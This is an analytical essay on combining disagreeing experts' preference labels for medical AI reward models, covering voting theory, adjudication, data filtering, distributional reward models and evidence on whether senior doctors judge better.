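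Methods that estimate skill treat differences in values as mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines social media posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Of the test-set posts on which the labellers disagreed, 42.6% received only the labels "hateful" and "offensive". The labellers also highlighted the words behind their choices. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, more than half the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. This suggests that they read the posts in the same way but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful, although three labellers per post are too few to rule out carelessness. Dawid and Skene's method would record a person with a low threshold as someone who often mislabels offensive posts.

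A vote about values needs a different justification, such as fairness. Majority rule has a strong claim to fairness when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is then the only rule that treats voters equally, treats the options equally, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Reward models, however, rank many answers at once, a case his proof does not cover.

### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

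Suppose five doctors rank three answers to the patient with a tight chest: the earlier A (go to the emergency department today) and B (see a doctor this week), and a third, C (wait for next month's appointment). Three doctors rank them A, B, C. The other two, who worry most about false alarms, rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 |
| A against C | 3–2 |
| B against C | 5–0 |

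A beats both rivals because three of the five doctors rank it first, but the reward model gives B the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the model follows the Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each rival below it on each doctor's list. A gets two points from each of the three doctors who rank it first, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. C gets 2.

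This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's total of predicted wins equal its total of actual wins, and those totals are the Borda counts. With A's score fixed at 0, the fit puts B at about 0.31 and C at about −1.24. The model then predicts that 58% of doctors prefer B to A, when only 40% do. One score per answer can't reproduce all three results in the table, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

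The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model free to give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the Borda count approximates what a real reward model learns. The ranking matches the order of the answers' average benefit when the doctors' disagreements are equally large and similarly distributed for every answer. The two can diverge when some answers divide doctors much more than others do, as A does here.

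B may be the right winner. It is a reasonable compromise, because no doctor ranks it last, while two rank A last. A stronger objection is that the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by 3–2. A developer could therefore change which of two serious answers wins by adding weak ones to the comparison, perhaps without noticing.

The Borda count also gives doctors a reason to misreport their views. If two of the doctors who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B would fall to 5 points and A would win with 6. The reward model would then learn from two doctors that waiting until next month is better than seeing a doctor this week, which neither believes.

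Votes also don't measure how much better one option is than the other. Suppose half the doctors think B would do 3 units more good than A, and the other half think it would do 1 unit less. On average they favour B by 1 unit. If the figures were 1 unit more and 3 units less, they would on average favour A by 1 unit. The vote splits evenly in both cases. The paper uses an example like this to prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

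### Other voting rules

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers alternatives to the Borda count. The Copeland rule scores each answer by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it, so A would score 2, B 0 and C −2. The maximin rule scores each answer by its worst result against any rival, which is 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. A wins under both rules, and a developer can apply either to ordinary pairwise votes. Many other rules need each doctor's full ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that among rules that award points by position in each ranking, only the Borda count can be calculated from pairwise results.

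To use Copeland or maximin, a developer has to train a model that predicts the vote for each pair of answers, instead of one that scores each answer separately. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and a new answer can't be scored without other answers to compare it with. The majority's preferences can also form a cycle. If three doctors rank the answers A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Copeland scores all three answers 0, so there is no winner.

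No voting rule can remove every problem of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, any rule that always turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must have at least one of three faults. It may overrule a unanimous preference, let one voter decide everything, or let the ranking of A against B depend on how voters rank C. The Borda count has the third fault.

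Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so a developer could avoid it by asking doctors for more than a ranking. Scores from 1 to 5 show how strongly a doctor feels, but doctors differ in how strictly they score, as the three psychiatrists did, and they can exaggerate. Asking which answers are acceptable is simpler, and it can change the winner. In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, when each prompt had a single winner, the first of the three answers won on 57 prompts and the second on only 36. But across all prompts, participants accepted the second answer 220 times and the first 212 times. With three people judging each prompt, ties must have been common, and how the researchers broke them may explain part of the first answer's lead in prompts won.

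A developer can also put off choosing a rule by training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell tried this on data that mixed judgements about which answer was more helpful with judgements about which was less harmful. They then gave the models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range and scored each answer by the bottom of that range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

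Judging an answer by the bottom of the range is itself a decision about values, because it gives the most weight to whoever likes the answer least. For the patient with a tight chest, this method would probably favour B, which none of the five doctors ranks last. It would also let a small group of doctors block any answer they strongly dislike, even if the other doctors are right to prefer it.

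## What happens to models trained on different experts' labels

Developers usually settle experts' disagreements by majority vote before they train or test a reward model. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well AI models judge medical answers, is one example. It contains 1,026 questions about medical images, including scans and tissue slides, each paired with two AI answers. Three general practitioners with four to five years' experience chose the better answer on six qualities, such as accuracy and relevance, and a majority vote settled the uncertain cases.

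Ding and colleagues checked 84 of the uncertain cases and report that at least two of the three doctors agreed every time, which is guaranteed when three people choose between two options. The finding that all three agreed on most of the six qualities is more informative. But radiologists or pathologists would normally read some of these images, so three generalists could easily make the same mistakes, and a vote wouldn't correct them.

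Other medical AI researchers use different rules for deciding the correct answer, even for the same disease. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and AI systems can detect it in photographs of the eye. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022) used the majority vote of three ophthalmologists. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), two optometrists graded the photographs and a senior retina specialist settled their disagreements. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) relied on a single ophthalmologist with more than fifteen years' experience. The same AI system could score differently on the same photographs depending on the rule used.

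### Eleven intensive care consultants

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how the choice of expert affects a model. It used ratings from 11 intensive care consultants (the most senior grade of hospital doctor in Britain) at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant rated the same 60 hourly patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). The records consisted of the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, the patient's blood pressure and heart rate, the oxygen level in the blood, and the share of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing.

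The researchers trained a separate classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on each consultant's ratings. They then ran all 11 classifiers on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the next hour, and half from patients who died there in that time. A rating of A counted as correct if the patient was discharged, and a rating of E if the patient died.

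The classifiers often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.255 between pairs. They agreed less about patients who were about to leave than about those who were about to die. They also relied on different information. One consultant's classifier based an A mainly on the dose of noradrenaline, one of the two drugs, while another's depended most on how much oxygen the patient needed. Some of the disagreement may come from the classifiers themselves, though, because 60 examples are very few to learn from.

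Sylolypavan and colleagues next tried combining the consultants' ratings. They first measured how "learnable" each consultant was by training a classifier on part of that consultant's ratings and testing whether it could predict the rest. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A classifier trained on the majority rating of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the Bern records, while one trained on the majority rating of only the consultants with learnability scores above 0.7 scored 0.438. These are F1 scores, which in this case equal the share of records the classifier got right.

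The second figure is much better than the first, and better than those of almost all the individual consultants' classifiers. But both are poor, given that half of the Bern patients left alive and a classifier that always answered A would therefore have scored 0.5.

The scores are this low partly because the test contained only the two extremes. Suppose a dying patient's record gets four votes for E, five for D and two for C. The most common rating is D, so a classifier that learns it gets no credit when the patient dies, even though nine of the 11 consultants rated the patient D or E. Some consultants hardly used the extremes. One of the most learnable gave an E to a single record out of 60, and the resulting classifier gave an E to 39 of the Bern records (1.5%), so it can't have identified more than 3% of the 1,300 deaths. Another reason is that the consultants rated how ill a patient was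 at that moment, and a patient can be extremely ill without dying in the next hour.

A second experiment suggests that the full majority did worse largely because it rarely gave extreme ratings. Sylolypavan and colleagues averaged each classifier's ratings over the last five hours before 1,064 patients left or died, treating A to E as 1 to 5. Under a strict rule, only an average of exactly 1 counted as predicting discharge and only an average above 4 as predicting death, and the selective majority again did much better than the full majority. Under a looser rule, which counted 3 or below as discharge and 4 or above as death, all the consultants' classifiers improved and the selective majority was only slightly ahead.

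The study also concluded that there may be no "super expert" whose judgement should override the others'. Sylolypavan and colleagues couldn't test this directly because the ratings were anonymous and they didn't know who was more senior. They reasoned that if some consultants were better, those whose classifiers did well on the Glasgow records should also do well in Bern. The correlation between performance in Glasgow and Bern was 0.51 in the first experiment, but −0.51 in the second under the looser scoring rule. With only 11 consultants, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

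Learnability is also a poor measure of seniority or skill. A classifier could easily learn from a consultant who looked only at the noradrenaline dose, but that consultant could still be a bad judge of how ill patients are. The study shows that the choice of consultants changes the model a lot, but it gives only weak evidence about which consultants to choose.

### Discussion instead of a vote

Experts can also discuss the cases they disagree on. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared such adjudication with a majority vote. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-point scale. They then reviewed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed.

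Individual specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the cases that were moderate or worse according to the final grades. A majority vote of the specialists, without discussion, would have found 88%. Each specialist had a false alarm rate of about 1%.

Condorcet's calculation gives almost the same figure. If three specialists each find 78% of cases and their misses are independent, their majority vote finds 88%. The vote seems to have worked as well as the theorem allows, but the study's design hides shared misses, which would make it work worse. The specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed about, so if all three missed the disease in a photograph, its final grade was healthy and nobody counted the miss.

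Discussion helped partly because many errors were easy to recognise once somebody pointed them out. Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist reviewed the cases where their majority vote differed from the final grades. The most common cause of these differences, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease.

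Other disagreements were about where one grade ended and the next began. The specialists found the official definitions unclear in places, so they agreed on more precise ones, and many of the disagreements went away. Their grades became more consistent, but they hadn't learned anything new about the patients, and three other specialists might have drawn the lines elsewhere.

The effect of adjudication on the AI model is harder to isolate. Krause and colleagues trained the model on more than 1.6 million photographs with grades that hadn't been adjudicated, then used the adjudicated grades of another 3,737 photographs to choose settings such as the image resolution. On the test photographs, the model scored 0.986 for detecting moderate or worse disease, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. The score is the chance that the model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The new model also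 had more training data, sharper images and a newer design, so adjudication can't explain the whole improvement.

When Krause and colleagues raised the image resolution, their models' detection of mild or worse disease hardly improved when scored against the specialists' majority vote, but rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when scored against the adjudicated grades. A microaneurysm that fills one pixel or less in a small image fills about seven in a larger one. Models with sharper images could therefore probably find small lesions that the majority had overlooked, and scoring against the majority vote counted those findings as mistakes. Adjudication was valuable mainly because it let the researchers see which model was better.

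A reward model developer could copy this approach by training on ordinary votes and paying for discussion of only a small set of test comparisons. There were about 0.2% as many adjudicated photographs used to choose settings as photographs used for training.

Later work supports adjudication but also gives reasons for caution. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022) found that specialists who treat retinopathy every day still differ considerably when they grade photographs, and suggests that training and adjudication might partly help. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022), two graders read each photograph and an arbitration step produced the final grade. The final grades agreed much more closely with the second grader's (a kappa of 0.84) than with the first's (0.66). It is unclear from the kappas whether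 the second graders were more accurate or the arbitration favoured them for some other reason.

Most of this research also compares doctors with other doctors. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models* (2026), a review of 41 studies of AI for retinopathy, describes expert reading of the photographs as the standard of correctness. Studies that use this standard don't need to check whether patients later lost any sight.

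Discussion can raise agreement on AI answers too. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier project in which OpenAI researchers compared AI-written summaries of online posts. The researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Some presumably noticed mistakes, but others may just have given in. If the psychiatrists whose grades followed different clinical outlooks had discussed their grades, they could easily have settled on a common one that hid a lasting disagreement.

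### Which comparisons to train on

A developer can leave disputed comparisons out of the training data instead of settling the disagreement. Two studies seem to support opposite advice about this.

Gooding and Mansoor used the same collection of summary comparisons, in which some pairs had many votes. On one pair, 22 people split 11 to 11, while on another all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: the highest-agreement comparisons, the lowest-agreement ones, a mixture covering the whole range, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixture produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one.

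They also measured how well each reward model's scores correlated with experts' ratings of a different set of summaries. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical ranking.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
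| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasise the mixture's good results for coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge. But the mixture did badly on factual consistency, which matters most in medicine. The high-agreement set did best on that quality, while the random sample had the highest average across all four. As they acknowledge, the random sample contained a similar range of agreement to the mixture, so the table is better evidence against training only on disputed pairs than for any particular way of selecting pairs.

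Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend keeping the clear-cut comparisons. They used Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 comparisons. Each comparison has only one label, so they could not count votes to find the clear-cut ones. Instead, they trained a first reward model on all the data they had set aside for reward modelling and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each comparison. They discarded the comparisons with the smallest gaps and trained a new reward model on the rest.

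Lin and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model using a reward model, then had GPT-4 compare its answers with the ones people had chosen in the original data. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers better 80% of the time when the reward model had learned from every pair, and 90% of the time when it had learned from only the clearest 60% of pairs. Two other chat models also improved. Performance fell again when more than about half of the pairs were discarded.

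Lin and colleagues explain the benefit with the Bradley–Terry formula. If 55% of people would prefer A, a single label will be B 45% of the time, and training treats that label as certain. A single label is much closer to the true share when 95% of people would judge the pair the same way. Collecting more votes would also solve the problem, but they calculate that estimating the share to within ten percentage points can take up to 97 votes per pair, and few developers could pay that many doctors.

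The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, the most evenly split pairs were the least useful, but keeping only the clearest pairs was also a mistake. The studies differ mostly on the pairs in between, where the number of labels matters. With one label per pair, a developer can't tell a 60–40 split from a unanimous preference, and the label will often be for the response that fewer experts prefer. With ten or twenty labels, the developer can see that experts slightly prefer one response, and the reward model can learn a small difference that the clearest pairs don't contain.

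The studies also measured clarity differently. Gooding and Mansoor counted people's votes, while Lin and colleagues used a reward model's confidence, measured as the gap between its scores for the two answers. That gap can be large because the model is biased. For example, if the model has learned that longer answers win, it will give a large gap to any pair with very different lengths, and filtering will keep those pairs. To check their measure, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original human label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. The gap therefore helps identify reliable labels, but GPT-4 may share some of the reward model's biases.

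Filtering also made the reward models more confident without making them more accurate. Lin and colleagues report that the models' accuracy on test comparisons stayed about the same, but their "calibrated accuracy" rose. This is the average confidence with which a model's scores favour the labelled answer. Greater confidence may help when one answer is better, but on the chest-pain question it would turn a modest lead for the emergency department into a large one.

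Neither study used medical experts, and a developer can't tell from the level of agreement alone why experts split on a pair of answers. Ten doctors might split evenly because the two answers are almost identical, in which case the developer loses little by discarding the pair. But if they split because five of them consistently accept more risk, discarding it removes the kind of question the reward model needs training on.

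### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer can filter the people instead of the comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded preferences aren't preferences, because people with no settled opinion still answer when asked. In one dataset of ratings of AI answers, the same person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

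In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on a 0-to-100 scale, than the less consistent half.

The 18.6% seems too high for what it describes, because it appears to add up the results of two different experiments. In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the consistent half and 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150 requests. Removing the inconsistent raters alone would have flipped about 11% of the verdicts,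 which is still a lot.

The inconsistency measure is a bigger problem. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and checked how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates every request about self-harm at 95 will look more consistent than someone who rates a worried parent's question lower than a request for instructions. This could also explain part of the 13-point difference, because people who rate everything near the top of the scale have high averages and little variation.

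Other parts of the study avoid this problem. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version. That gap is hard to defend as a considered judgement, although the comparison used only three pairs of requests and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

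The consistency filter in Ghafouri and colleagues' study also selected the people who saw more harm. Their raters weren't doctors, and they didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, but filtering medical preference data for consistency could skew it in a similar way. If cautious doctors were also more consistent, the same filter would push a reward model towards sending more people with chest pain to hospital.

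A better check is to show each doctor some comparisons twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats wouldn't identify a doctor who consistently applies a mistaken rule, though.

### Keeping the experts apart

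All the methods above produce one label per comparison or one score per answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects a reward model when people disagree. They obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets and found a real split in 39% and 24% of the comparisons. In samples they examined by hand, answer length played a part in about 40% of the splits, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other.

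The reward models didn't clearly separate comparisons people disagreed on from those they agreed on. In one experiment, a model learned to predict scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when people agreed which was better, and by 0.86 points when most people called a tie. When people strongly favoured opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

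Training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice didn't solve the problem. In the dataset with more split votes, it lowered a Bradley–Terry model's average confidence from 66% to 58% on ties, but also from 79% to 67% on comparisons where the labelers agreed.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had done. The centre of the range shows how good people think the answer is on average, and its width shows how much they differ. To see what the width adds, suppose the scores people would give each answer follow a bell curve and vary independently. The share of people who prefer A is then

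$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma$ is the spread, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. If A's average is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, about 92% of people prefer A. If both spreads are 2, only 64% do. An ordinary reward model can represent the second case only by moving the two scores closer together, which makes a fierce disagreement look the same as two similar answers.

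The new models were better than standard reward models at picking out the split comparisons, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It isn't clear that they would do as well in medicine, where attempts to predict disagreement from the text of HealthBench's conversations and answers did little better than guessing. Many of the splits that Zhang and colleagues studied concerned length and format, which are visible in the answers, unlike a doctor's tolerance for risk.

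Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models used as judges tend to pick a winner even when people disagree. These judges gave lower scores to systems that asked the user to clarify a vague request. This could do harm in medicine, where missing information is one of the better-supported causes of disagreement among doctors and asking for it is often the right response.

A range of scores shows that doctors disagree, but not which doctors are on which side. Gooding and Mansoor describe a 2022 method, by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, that keeps track of who disagrees with whom. One network processes the text, and a separate output for each annotator predicts that person's label. For a panel of ten doctors, the model might predict seven votes for A and three for B on a new pair of answers. The developer could then decide whether to count the votes equally, give some doctors more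 weight, or report the split. The method needs enough labels from each doctor to learn that doctor's habits, which are hard to get when the panel is large and each doctor grades few answers.

Hosseini and colleagues' method needs less data because it describes each expert with a single number, a trust value. But the larger group of experts still determines what the method learns. In a simulation with one reliable expert and three who tended to give the wrong answer, it learned the opposite of the truth in all 200 runs.

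Even when most experts were reliable, the method's success depended on the starting scores. It worked when every answer started with the same score. When the scores started out large and random, it found the right direction in only 36% of the runs with three reliable experts and one wrong one, because the experts who happened to agree with those scores gained trust first. Hosseini and colleagues mention a related method that uses a small set of trusted comparisons to choose between versions of the model. In medicine, these comparisons could come from cases with known outcomes, which would give a well-informed minority some chance of prevailing.

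### When doctors overrule an AI system

Doctors produce another kind of preference data whenever they override an AI system's recommendation by rejecting it and doing something else. Unlike a vote on two written answers, an override affects a real patient, and the developer can later find out what happened. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose training reward models on these overrides. They work for Altitude, which uses an AI platform in chronic disease care. They have not yet shown that the method works, and say that validation is "underway".

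The main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The AI system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines support and that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. One clinician checks that the patient's kidney function and potassium are in range, and accepts. Another has never started the drug without help and refers the patient to a cardiologist to be safe. A third accepts too, but does so for 95% of all recommendations. Only the first clinician has given a considered opinion about this drug for this patient.

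Singh and colleagues sort clinicians' overrides of a system's recommendations into five kinds. The clinician may have information about the patient that the system lacks, disagree with the recommendation on medical grounds, lack the time or staff to follow it, be bound by a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry it out. Only overrides based on medical disagreement should directly change how the system ranks treatments. Since clinicians rarely state their reasons, the system would have to infer the kind of override from their other decisions.

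The danger they want to avoid is that a system stops recommending a good treatment because too few clinicians feel able to provide it. Suppose 70% of clinicians override the correct recommendation out of inexperience and the other 30%, who are experienced, accept it. A majority vote would drop the drug. Singh and colleagues instead give each clinician a capability $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and a weight that increases with it:

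$$\beta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

This weight enters their training formula twice. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model, and it multiplies the clinician's contribution to training. The experienced 30% therefore win if

$$0.3\,\beta_{\text{high}}^2 > 0.7\,\beta_{\text{low}}^2, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{\beta_{\text{high}}}{\beta_{\text{low}}} > \sqrt{\frac{7}{3}} \approx 1.53$$

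With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, setting $\beta_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta_1 = 1$ gives a weight ratio of 2, and the system keeps recommending the drug. Raising $\beta_0$ to 2 lowers the ratio to 1.32, and the system drops the drug. Whether the method protects the correct recommendation therefore depends on how someone sets these two constants.

It also depends on measuring capability properly. The system would first estimate capability from credentials, years of experience and specialty, and then from how well the current reward model predicts each clinician's decisions. If the model initially agrees with the 70%, the system will rate the experienced clinicians as less capable and give them even less weight. The Dawid–Skene method mistook the best doctor for the worst for the same reason.

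Singh and colleagues know this and use patients' outcomes as an outside check. If the treatments a reward model prefers are associated with worse outcomes in a separate set of patients, the developer rejects the model and starts again. This check is an advantage over ordinary preference data, but outcomes are hard to interpret. Clinicians may refer their sickest patients to a cardiologist, so referral could look harmful even if it helps. Patients also change insurers or hospitals, which leaves their records incomplete.

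Singh and colleagues also point out that once the system stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so no new data will show that dropping it was a mistake. They suggest that the system should occasionally bring back dropped recommendations and compare them with guidelines.

The proposal also makes a treatment's value depend partly on how the clinic earns money. Singh and colleagues include the payment contract in the reward model because the same referral can make money under one contract and lose it under another. They favour contracts that pay for results, such as controlled blood pressure, and argue that these bring the clinic's interests closer to the patient's. But a patient might reasonably expect a system that recommends heart drugs to ignore the clinic's contract.

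None of these experiments compares majority vote, seniority weighting and evidence grading on the same set of expert preferences. The Glasgow researchers had 11 complete sets of ratings and a test against patient outcomes, but they didn't know which experts were more senior and didn't grade any evidence. A direct comparison would need doctors of known seniority to judge the same AI answers, and someone to grade the research behind each answer. Researchers could then train one reward model under each rule and test all three on cases with known outcomes.

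## Whether senior experts judge better

If experience makes doctors better judges, a developer should give senior doctors' votes more weight. Nobody has tested this on a reward model, but researchers have spent decades comparing the patients of older and younger doctors.

### The case for seniority weighting

Senior doctors have seen more rare cases. Suppose a dangerous condition causes one in 2,000 cases of chest pain. A doctor who has seen 500 patients with chest pain has about a 22% chance of having seen it, while one who has seen 10,000 almost certainly has.

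Senior experts are also accountable for their decisions. In a hospital, the senior doctor usually has to answer for a missed heart attack, which is a good reason to think carefully about each case but also a reason to be overcautious. However, a doctor who compares AI answers for a developer is not responsible for a patient.

By custom, a senior doctor often settles disagreements between junior colleagues, as the retina specialist did for the two optometrists in the eye-camera study. On a yes-or-no question, this is equivalent to a majority vote of three if the senior judges independently, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Suppose two junior doctors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They split on 42% of cases, and a senior doctor who is right 90% of the time brings the overall accuracy to

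$$0.49 + 0.42 \times 0.9 = 0.868$$

or about 87%. If the senior doctor is no better than the other two, the accuracy is still 78%, so the custom does no harm.

Seniority weighting can let one senior doctor overrule several colleagues who agree. Under the formula for optimal weights, a senior doctor must be right about 93% of the time to merit the same weight as three doctors who are each right 70% of the time.

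### Years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 sets of results on how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Thirteen found no relationship, two found that performance rose and then fell, and only two favoured the more experienced doctors.

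In all 12 studies of medical knowledge, younger doctors or more recent graduates did better. In one survey of 1,211 doctors about heart attack treatments, those under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. A reward model that gave extra weight to the older doctors' votes could have learned to reward recommendations of lidocaine.

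Most of this evidence compares doctors with current standards of care, which recent graduates have only just learned. Only seven of the studies measured patient outcomes. Four found worse results for more experienced doctors on at least one measure, and three found no difference. The strongest study, according to Choudhry and colleagues, covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27%, so this result is only borderline significant. The argument for seniority is strongest for diagnosis and complex cases. Choudhry and colleagues point out that experienced doctors may be better at these, but that nobody had rigorously assessed it.

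Older doctors could also have worse results because they treat sicker patients. To reduce this problem, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, studied hospitalists, who work almost entirely with hospital inpatients and generally treat whoever arrives during their shifts. They compared doctors within the same hospital, using data on 736,537 admissions and 18,854 doctors. Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues (2018), in *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients*, used a similar method for 892,187 emergency or urgent operations by 45,826 surgeons and found the opposite trend, with older surgeons having better results.

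| Age of doctor | Hospitalists' patients who died within 30 days | Surgeons' patients who died in hospital or within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% | 6.6% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% | 6.3% |

If age itself caused the difference among hospitalists, one more patient in every 77 died under the oldest group than would have under the youngest. The difference among surgeons was much smaller, at about one patient in 333. Tsugawa and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because hospitalists rely more on knowledge and surgeons more on manual skill. Doctors who compare AI answers need only the knowledge, so the hospitalist result is the better guide for a developer.

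It is also uncertain whether older surgeons get better results. The meta-analysis *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* found that the oldest surgeons' patients had 14% higher mortality than middle-aged surgeons' patients, although the studies it combined varied widely.

Among hospitalists, the effect of age depended on how many patients they treated. For those with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, the odds of a patient dying were 19% higher for each extra ten years of the doctor's age. The increase was 6% for those with about 90 to 200 admissions, and age had no clear effect above that. Regular practice may keep a doctor's skills up to date, or doctors whose skills are declining may cut back their work. In either case, a developer would learn more from a doctor's current caseload than from their age.

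The hospitalist study can't show that doctors get worse as they age. Hospital medicine became a recognised specialty only in the 1990s, so many of the older doctors had trained for a different job. If that explains the result, today's young hospitalists may still perform well at 60, and a rule that favoured younger doctors would eventually stop working.

### Rank, caseload and specialty

Seniority can mean rank instead of age. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,702 operations by British consultants with 11,365 by residents, surgeons still in training. In both groups, 12.5% of patients died within four months, and there was still no clear difference in deaths after adjusting for how the patients differed. Some complications were more common among the residents' patients, including kidney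 injury (4.2% against 2.7%).

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the surgeon's rank, because hospitals don't assign operations at random. When residents operated with a consultant in the room, 3.3% of patients needed another operation, compared with 1.7% when no consultant was there. The consultants probably attended the harder cases, since their presence can hardly have caused the extra reoperations.

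Caseload has clearer effects when doctors repeat the same task. *Association of mortality and physician experience in prehospital anaesthesia*, a Finnish study of helicopter doctors, found that 38% of patients died within 30 days when the doctor had the least experience of giving anaesthesia outside hospital, compared with 26% when the doctor had the most. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were still about 40% lower with the most experienced doctors. *The effect of surgeon volume on outcomes after total hip arthroplasty* found that the odds of death within three months of a hip replacement were 1.8 times as high with surgeons who did few of these operations.

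Reading medical images is closer to judging AI answers than performing manual procedures is. Diana Buist and colleagues reported in 2011 that American radiologists who read more mammograms each year raised fewer false alarms and found about the same share of cancers. In the 2015 study of breast biopsies, pathologists who saw fewer such cases each week disagreed with the specialist panel more often.

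In 2004, William Barlow and colleagues found that radiologists who had been reading mammograms for longer raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. They required stronger signs before calling a woman back, but were no more accurate overall.

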